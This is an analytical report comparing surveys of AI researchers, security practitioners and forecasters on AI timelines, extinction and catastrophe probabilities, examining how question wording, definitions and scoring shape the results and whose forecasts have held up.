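When AI Impacts asked the same researchers when machines could take over every occupation, their 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years later than their date for tasks. This makes little sense if we take both answers literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, and if a machine can do each of them better and more cheaply in 2042, it is hard to see why the whole job couldn't be automated until 2098. Respondents may have been thinking of laws, or of patients who insist on a human surgeon, when they considered whole occupations. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, although different definitions and wordings probably contribute.

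The 2042 date is mainly useful for tracking opinion, because AI Impacts has kept the question almost the same since 2016.

A newer poll suggests that many researchers now expect powerful AI much sooner, though its definition is easier to meet. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the poll, which Cybernews, a technology news site, ran among 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Twenty-two percent said it already exists, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. But 52 percent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

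A chatbot that writes good legal memos might meet that definition, but to meet AI Impacts' definition, machines would also have to lay bricks more cheaply than bricklayers. So the two surveys can't show how far expectations have moved since 2024.

### How likely they think extinction is

In December 2024 the median answer to AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high percentages.

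Some respondents got one of two other versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 26 percent put the probability at 25 percent or more.

The median doubled in 14 months, from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small number of respondents move from one to the other, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers and few say 7 percent. Across the three versions in 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If that share had been two points lower, the combined median would have been below 10, and perhaps as low as 5.

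Press reports often simplify the question as well as the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 round as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered disempowerment. A researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance that machines permanently take over while people live on will answer 10 percent. IFLScience mistakenly called the 5 percent figure the mean, which was about three times as high.

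The answers also don't establish how likely extinction is. Researchers who train neural networks know a lot about how models fail, but nobody has data on how often a technology like this destroys a civilisation. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' own warning that even expert estimates may be inaccurate here.

### Whether asking about extinction suggests it

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has objected that asking about extinction puts the idea into respondents' heads. Someone who had never considered it might reason that the pollsters must have some grounds for asking, and type 5 percent to be safe. Answering zero looks closed-minded, and very few people will type 0.001.

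AI Impacts has partly addressed the concern that its questions steer respondents towards catastrophe. In 2023, it asked half of them about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. It also worded the extinction question in several ways and assigned the versions at random, which shows how much the answers depend on phrasing.

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Who got the question | Median |
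|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | About a quarter | 10% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" for humans, for example through extinction | Everyone | 5% |

The version about control got the highest median, even though a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is only one kind of AI disaster and so can't be more likely than all kinds combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have had much the same views. Naming a specific path to disaster may have made it easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

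The difference is smaller than the doubled median suggests. As IFLScience quotes from the 2023 paper, the share of respondents who saw roughly a one in ten chance or more ranged from 41 to 51 percent across the first three versions, and was 38 percent for the fourth. (The quoted passage says "greater than 10 percent", but it must mean at least 10, or the median for the version about control would have been above 10.)

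AI Impacts found a median of at least 5 percent with all four versions of its question, and concludes that the finding holds however the question is worded. But all four versions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show how either choice affects the answers.

Asking for a percentage may matter far more than the wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which the institute asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others had to complete the phrase "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was lower by a factor of 750,000:

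0.05 / 750,000 ≈ 1 in 15 million

The lightning example probably suggested an answer too, a tiny one, so the lower figure is not necessarily closer to what people believe. The people in that test were not necessarily AI researchers, who may be more used to small probabilities, and the question was about extinction from any cause. But if a change of format has even a thousandth of that effect on researchers, it matters much more than any variation AI Impacts has tried. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random tenth of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

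An open question avoids suggesting an answer, because respondents have to name the danger themselves. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This appears to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4 percent response rate, its unclear method of choosing whom to invite, and its exclusion of about a fifth of completed responses.

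Even if the 3 percent is accurate, it doesn't contradict the 51 percent. A researcher may think that AI has a one in ten chance of ending human civilisation at some point and still be more concerned about a biased hiring program that is already in use. Few researchers think of extinction first when asked an open question, but many give it more than a negligible chance when AI Impacts asks about it. Dietterich's objection is a reason not to treat the 5 or 10 percent as a considered forecast, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of respondents in 2024 answered 25 percent or more, since someone being polite about an unfamiliar idea would be unlikely to choose a number that high.

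### Which dangers concern them most

AI Impacts also lists specific scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports the share of December 2024 respondents who thought a scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
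| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69 to 72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 69 to 72% |
| AI makes economic inequality worse | 69 to 72% |
| Powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Like IST's practitioners, researchers worried most about what people will do with AI. Scenarios in which an AI system itself is the problem ranked well below that, although nearly half the respondents still thought they deserved substantial concern.

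The scenarios that ranked highest had already begun. Deepfakes were familiar to everyone in the field by December 2024, when there was no known case of AI helping to make an engineered virus. The 83 percent for false information may therefore partly reflect certainty that it is happening, and doesn't mean that researchers expect it to do more harm than a virus would.

The figures for badly set goals and for extinction are easier to reconcile than they look. A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction may rate badly set goals as a low concern because they think most of the danger is more than thirty years away. Another may put the chance at 2 percent and still rate badly set goals as extremely concerning because the loss would be so great.

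Other surveys have found a similar order. Playtech reports that most respondents in the Cybernews poll saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed AI practitioners and the public, found that inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns, as did the Pew Research Center in 2025.

The Cybernews respondents were still concerned about AI itself. Thirty percent considered it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent considered it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent said it was not plausible at all. An event with a 3 percent chance is plausible, so these answers don't show that respondents thought the risk was likely. With about 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

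### Safety research and pace

Seventy-two percent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority. This is the closest they came to agreement on policy. Agreeing was easy for them, because more safety research means more work for people with their skills, and they didn't have to say what should receive less money in exchange.

The researchers agreed much less on how fast AI should develop. If everyone answered both questions, at least 6 percent wanted both more safety research and faster AI development. These views are consistent, since someone who expects AI to cure diseases may want it soon and also want somebody to check that it works.

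The share of researchers who favoured a "much slower" pace rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024. Each survey had well over a thousand respondents, so the change is probably real if similar kinds of people answered both.

Opinion may have shifted further since then. Almost 40 percent of the Cybernews respondents in October 2026 said development of the most advanced AI should slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. The higher figure probably comes from the same poll and combines respondents who would slow development with those who would stop it.

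The apparent large swing from the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in 2024 may come from differences between the surveys. AI Impacts asked what pace would make researchers most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what ought to happen, and apparently only about the most advanced systems. A researcher might want frontier companies to slow down but hospitals to adopt AI faster. Cybernews also counted people who had only contributed to a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed. Repeating AI Impacts' question would show whether opinion has moved.

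Surveys of whether AI will do good in the long run can give very different results depending on who is asked and what the question is. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 33 percent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of its long-term impact. In the Cybernews poll, 49 percent expected a good effect on humanity, and in Pew's 2025 survey, 56 percent of AI experts expected a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. Depending on the survey, a journalist could report that a third, about half, or most of AI experts are hopeful. All three groups may also differ from the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys.

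The public was less hopeful in both surveys that included it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found that 10 percent of the public had a favourable view, and Pew found 17 percent. AI experts can therefore appear more worried in a news story that compares them with company executives, and more optimistic in one that compares them with the public.

### Weapons and military work

ML researchers have said much less about war than about deepfakes. AI Impacts' item on dangerous groups covers weapons held by people outside government, or perhaps by hostile states, but not the danger that AI will contribute to an unintended war between two governments. Neither AI Impacts nor Cybernews appears to have asked about an arms race.

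The best evidence on military questions is a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). It predates ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Those researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military work, and least to logistics software. They had high trust in scientific bodies and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

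This is better evidence of the researchers' values than of their fears. A researcher may refuse to build a weapon because she thinks it wrong to let a machine kill, even if she doubts that it would start a war. Another may think autonomous weapons quite likely to start a war and work on them anyway, because he wants his country to have the better ones.

Militaries were among the institutions that ML researchers trusted least in 2019, and nearly half of IST's respondents with government experience had served in the Defense Department. If that distrust persists, researchers might judge a military AI system more dangerous than officers do because they doubt the people who would run it. A new survey could test this by asking both groups about the same system under military control and under civilian control.

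### The two professions side by side

The table below shows the most similar questions side by side. IST's respondents ranked the threats of misuse, while AI Impacts' respondents rated them, so the similarity between the 72 percent for misuse and the 69 to 72 percent for dangerous groups is a coincidence.

The answers on extinction come closest to being comparable, because both are probabilities. But IST asked only about extinction by a certain date, while AI Impacts set no date and included disempowerment. IST's respondents also seem to have chosen from ranges, while the researchers entered a number. All these differences would tend to make the researchers' figure higher, even if the two professions agreed.

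| Threat | Security practitioners (IST) | ML researchers (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: weapons | Top three AI threats to US national security, April to July 2026: 72% included adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons | Concern over the next 30 years about dangerous groups making powerful tools, December 2024: 69 to 72% substantial or extreme |
| Misuse: disinformation | Same question, April to July 2026: 51% included automated disinformation | Concern over the next 30 years about the spread of false information, December 2024: 83% substantial or extreme |
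| War between states | Effect of AI on the risk of US-China escalation, April to July 2026: 54% said it would increase | |
| Loss of control | Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years, April to July 2026: median 33% | |
| Loss of control: AI with the wrong goals | | Concern over the next 30 years about powerful AI with badly set goals, December 2024: 46% substantial or extreme |
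| Extinction | Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years, April to July 2026: most gave less than 1% | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline, December 2024: median 10% |

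## Whether the two groups really differ, and whose forecasts hold up

IST's security practitioners seem to expect human-level AI about ten years sooner than the machine learning researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The practitioners' median for AGI-like systems is 2032, and the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence is 2042. The gap may come from the surveys themselves, so it doesn't necessarily show that the practitioners are more excitable or better informed than the researchers.

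### How to test an apparent gap

Readers can check a gap like this by comparing how each survey defined the event, how much harm it had to cause, by what date it had to happen, when people answered, and how the pollsters found them. For each difference between the surveys, they can ask how it would change the numbers if the two professions agreed. A difference that would widen the gap may explain all of it, while one that would narrow it may hide a larger disagreement.

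*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* includes a check of this kind and lists five mismatches that could explain why its Harvard audience was much more worried than AI Impacts' researchers. Nobody can tell how much each mismatch contributed, because all five could have affected the same gap.

The check is also worth doing when two numbers look alike. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to professional forecasters' and take this as a sign that different groups can all see the same leap in capability. But one of their two sources is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system, which only has to pass a few specific tests, while IST's AGI-like system has to match humans in every domain. If forecasters give the same date for a much easier target, they must expect the harder one later,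 so the similar dates would indicate disagreement. Officials who follow AI also read published forecasts, and some may have repeated a date they had seen.

### The ten years between 2032 and 2042

There is no harm threshold to match here, because both surveys asked about a capability. The other comparisons all turn up differences.

| What to compare | IST | AI Impacts | Likely effect on AI Impacts' date |
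|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Later |
| Assumption | None in the published definition | Science continues without major disruption | Earlier |
| Form of the question | Years for a 10, 50 and 90% chance | Half gave years, half gave chances for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead | Later |
| Calculation | Median of best guesses | Point where an averaged curve reaches 50% | Either way |
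| Fieldwork | April to July 2026 | December 2024 | Later |
| Selection | Professional contacts | Authors at leading conferences | Unclear |

The definition probably matters most. An AI system with human-level knowledge of plumbing might satisfy IST's definition, while AI Impacts' definition requires a machine that can do the plumbing for less than a plumber charges. AI Impacts' target is easier in one way, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so they didn't have to allow for customers who would rather hire a human.

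Forecast dates can shift by decades depending on the definition used. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave dates for when AI could do every task and every occupation that were 56 years apart, more than five times the apparent gap between the professions.

The form of the question has a smaller effect. In earlier rounds of the survey, people gave later dates when they estimated the chance of success by a fixed year than when they named the year themselves. IST only asked people to name years.

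The two dates also come from different calculations. IST took the middle best guess. In 2023 AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers have best guesses of 2030, 2035 and 2080. The median is 2035. If they put the chance of success by 2035 at 80, 50 and 5 percent, the averaged curve in that year stands at:

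(80 + 50 + 5) / 3 = 45 percent

The average curve therefore reaches 50 percent some time after 2035. If the third researcher had instead said 2040, with a 35 percent chance by 2035, the average for 2035 would be 55 percent and the curve would have reached 50 percent earlier. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. AI Impacts has published both 2059 and 2060 as the date from its 2022 survey.

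The researchers also answered about 17 months before IST opened its survey. Their date had become five years earlier in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If it kept moving at that speed:

5 × 17 / 14 ≈ 6 years

If that trend had continued, the researchers' forecast would have been about 2036 by the time IST's survey opened. The remaining four-year gap would come from the stricter definition and other factors, including any real difference between the professions. This estimate is rough, because a trend based on two surveys could easily have sped up or stopped.

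A poll taken closer to IST's fieldwork suggests the gap may be small. Playtech reports that 19.4 percent of AI researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll expected artificial general intelligence in three to five years. Adding those who expected it sooner or said it already exists brings the total to 66 percent. Among IST's practitioners, 63 percent gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier.

The near match makes a ten-year difference between the professions look unlikely. It doesn't prove that they agree, because the poll was small and the researchers might give later dates under IST's stricter definition.

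The labels also don't separate the two groups cleanly. IST's sample includes some academic and technical specialists in AI, a few of whom might have qualified for AI Impacts' survey too. IST could compare these specialists' answers with those of career officials who answered the same question in the same weeks, although the groups would be small.

### Studies that ask several professions the same question

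The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids most of these problems because everyone answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023). Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. All participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments.

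The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The table shows median forecasts for events before 2100.

| Event | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 8% | 4% |

The wording and the date can't explain these differences. AI specialists thought an AI catastrophe about six times as likely as superforecasters did. Nuclear specialists, the closest group in the tournament to IST's practitioners, thought a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as superforecasters did. So specialists in both fields were more worried about their own subject than good forecasters from outside it were. This is a reason not to read too much into a survey that finds engineers worried about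 AI and officers worried about escalation.

A single number for the whole tournament hides the difference between the AI specialists and the superforecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, attributes an extinction estimate of roughly 3 percent to the tournament's forecasters, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was almost eight times lower.

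Who took part could still explain some of the gap. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and parts of that movement have long been concerned about AI. AI specialists outside the movement might have given lower estimates.

Debate between the two sides changed few minds. In a follow-up, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks discussing the danger. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. If they had disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, their forecasts should have moved much closer together. So a seminar that introduces officials to AI engineers probably wouldn't produce agreement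 about catastrophe, though it might help with narrower questions.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, allows a more direct comparison of professions. Its first results showed no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists (Murphy et al., 2025). Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Many policy specialists have never worked in defence or intelligence, so their answers may not match those of security practitioners. Even so, this is the best evidence available that people in different professions expect similar things from AI when they answer the same questions.

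Experts within the panel disagree far more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports their answers on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. The middle half of IST's answers on loss of control ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Because people in the same group disagree this widely, their profession is a poor guide to their answers.

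The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, may misdescribe LEAP's best-known result. It says the average expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. It gives 28 percent for slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. A commenter on the post argues that panelists were instead estimating what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened.

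An expert's own forecast is easy to confuse with her prediction of what other experts will say. Suppose an economist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to call it rapid. Her answer to the panel's question is 23 percent, although she gives rapid progress no chance. The published figure may therefore partly measure what experts expect their colleagues to believe.

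### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The Delphi study produced the most alarming forecasts of any survey covered here. Its 272 experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

These experts seem far more worried than IST's practitioners, but the definitions of catastrophe are very different. Only 26 percent of the practitioners gave an AI catastrophe a chance of 10 percent or more, even though their forecasts covered two more decades.

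| Study | What counts as a catastrophe | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Queensland | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Late 2030 | Average of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, with a highest value of 21.5% |
| IST | Over 10 million deaths | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Deaths of over a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people | 2030 | Estimates from 0.01 to 0.35% |

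The threshold for deaths is ten times lower in the Delphi study than in IST's survey, and an event can also qualify through financial damage alone. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, by a White House estimate. An AI-assisted attack that cost ten times as much would reach the Delphi study's financial threshold, but IST wouldn't count it if nobody died. The Delphi researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the harms they were asking about already exceed that every year.

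The "comparable damage to society" is broader still and includes a global collapse of democracy or permanently entrenched authoritarian rule. This helps explain why experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Few of them were probably thinking of unemployment killing a million people within five years.

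The lower threshold would raise the Delphi experts' estimates and the shorter deadline would lower them, so the comparison with IST can't show which group is more worried. The experts also gave one combined answer for all the kinds of harm, so it is unclear how much of the 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, the highest-rated risk, came from deaths and how much from financial losses.

The studies also summarize answers differently. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while IST reports how many people chose at least 10 percent. If eight experts say 2 percent and two say 60 percent, the average is 13.6 percent, but only 20 percent of the group gave 10 percent or more. The same answers could therefore look alarming in one study and reassuring in the other.

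Nor should anyone add up the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent

But one AI-designed pandemic could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and, if a company had rushed the model out, competitive dynamics. If all the risks referred to the same few events, the chance of at least one would be about 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. The study warns against combining its numbers because of this overlap.

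The count of 18 out of 24 is less exact than it sounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For false information, the average was 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 8.9 to 18.1, so the true figure for similar experts could be below 10 percent.

Selection may also have raised the numbers. The researchers tracked 826 direct invitations and nominations, which led to 163 completed surveys. The other 109 or so respondents came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The paper acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they specialise in.

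One part of the Delphi study does match IST's survey fairly well. Each participant chose the three risks that concerned them most, much as IST's respondents picked their top three threats. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. IST's practitioners put misuse first and disinformation second. The percentages aren't comparable, because the Delphi experts had 24 options and IST asked only about US national security, but the rankings are comparable and suggest that both groups worry most about what hostile people will do with AI.

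Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also conclude from the Delphi study that AI experts share their respondents' concerns about information, since the study's experts named information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI. This is weaker support than the top-three results, because a sector can be vulnerable to many things. The two groups also aren't fully separate. Tkeshelashvili, the IST survey's lead author, is listed as a contributor to the Delphi paper, and many of the paper's contributors took part as experts. One person among 272 makes no difference to the numbers, but specialists in AI policy often appear in each other's surveys.

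### What happens when someone keeps score

Agreement between the professions would be more reassuring if either had a good forecasting record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them questions such as whether a government would fall or a country would go to war, then compared their answers with what happened.

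The average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as predicting that recent trends would continue. Experts did no better in their own specialty than well-informed people from other fields did. About 15 percent of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not. The experts who did best drew on many ideas and changed their minds often. Those who explained everything with one big theory did worst, although journalists liked them.

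Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues found the first superforecasters, amateurs who were consistently accurate on questions about world affairs. Their combined forecasts beat those of intelligence analysts with access to secret information, though some of that advantage may have come from a better method of combining the answers.

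These findings give reason to doubt security practitioners' predictions of how states will behave. But they are only about forecasts, not the rest of what experts know. A retired general may be poor at predicting whether there will be a war over Taiwan and still know how long it takes an alert to reach the president.

Researchers often score forecasts with a Brier score. Its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, so a forecaster who is often certain and sometimes wrong will score badly.

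In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament questions whose answers were known by then, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to each actual outcome as of summer 2025.

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
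| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI. If we treat each of the four outcomes as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.58 for the AI specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. This is a harsh test because all four events happened, so someone who always expected AI to succeed would have scored very well. Across all the questions that could be scored, including those on subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

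An earlier contest had a similar result. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests. On one of them, MATH, they expected the best model to score about 13 percent by June 2022, and it scored 50 percent. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

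In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence has also become earlier every time. Good forecasters should change their minds when they get new information, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If a group keeps moving its date earlier, its past dates were probably too late, and its current one may be too. This is only a reasonable suspicion, because there have been just four surveys, each of different people.

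These results don't show that experts have underestimated the danger, because a forecaster who misjudged when AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that it won't kill 10 million people. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and the long-term risk they expected, and the more accurate forecasters were neither the most worried nor the least worried.

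### Whom to believe on what

One answer is to treat engineers as the authority on what AI can do and security practitioners as the authority on what governments and armed groups will do with it. The Delphi researchers recruited specialists for a similar reason. They thought general forecasters wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart.

Dividing the work is most attractive for dangers that involve both machines and institutions. Suppose we want the chance that an AI warning system starts a war during a particular crisis. There is a 40 percent chance that the country has installed such a system, a 5 percent chance that it then raises a false alarm, and a 10 percent chance that leaders act on the alarm before checking it:

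0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.2 percent

An engineer can help estimate the 5 percent chance that the system fails, but she knows little about the 10 percent chance that frightened leaders act. If she assumes they act half the time, the combined estimate rises fivefold, to 1 percent. An officer who has sat through warning exercises can correct her, but he may have no idea how often the system fails. They would give a better answer together than either would alone.

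IST's respondents support part of this division. Many say that senior officials lack the technical knowledge to judge AI and that the policy community struggles to tell hype from reality. Their doubts about their own profession's judgement are a reason not to trust their dates for human-level AI over engineers' dates.

But the two kinds of knowledge overlap. One practitioner wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do in the near term and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. Another complained that companies' models "fail drastically" in national security settings. An engineer who has only seen a model perform well on clean data may not know how it will work on a ship with a bad connection and ten-year-old software. In the false-alarm example, how often leaders act on a warning also depends on how engineers design the system to present it.

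The other objection is that both professions know a lot but neither has shown that it can forecast, so experts should supply the facts and arguments, and people with a proven forecasting record should supply the probabilities. Tetlock's work is good evidence for this on political questions about a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence for relying on superforecasters to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, since they did worse than AI specialists on the tournament's AI questions. Superforecasters usually expect slow change, which works well for elections and borders but may be a poor guide to a technology that has been changing fast.

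Engineers have the better record on AI's capabilities over the next few years, though they have tended to be too cautious. Practitioners are the best source on the procedures, habits and pressures that shape how states behave, but their predictions deserve no special trust unless someone has scored them. Nobody has earned that trust on the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100, because a good record on questions that took one to three years to settle is weak evidence about events decades away. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance at around five years.

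IST and AI Impacts could easily improve on this by adding the same ten questions to their surveys, all about outcomes that will be known within a year. For example, they could ask whether a government will confirm that an AI agent disrupted a power grid, or whether the United States and China will sign an agreement on military AI. A year later, readers would know which group had done better on which kind of question, and whether the most worried people in each group had been more accurate than their colleagues.
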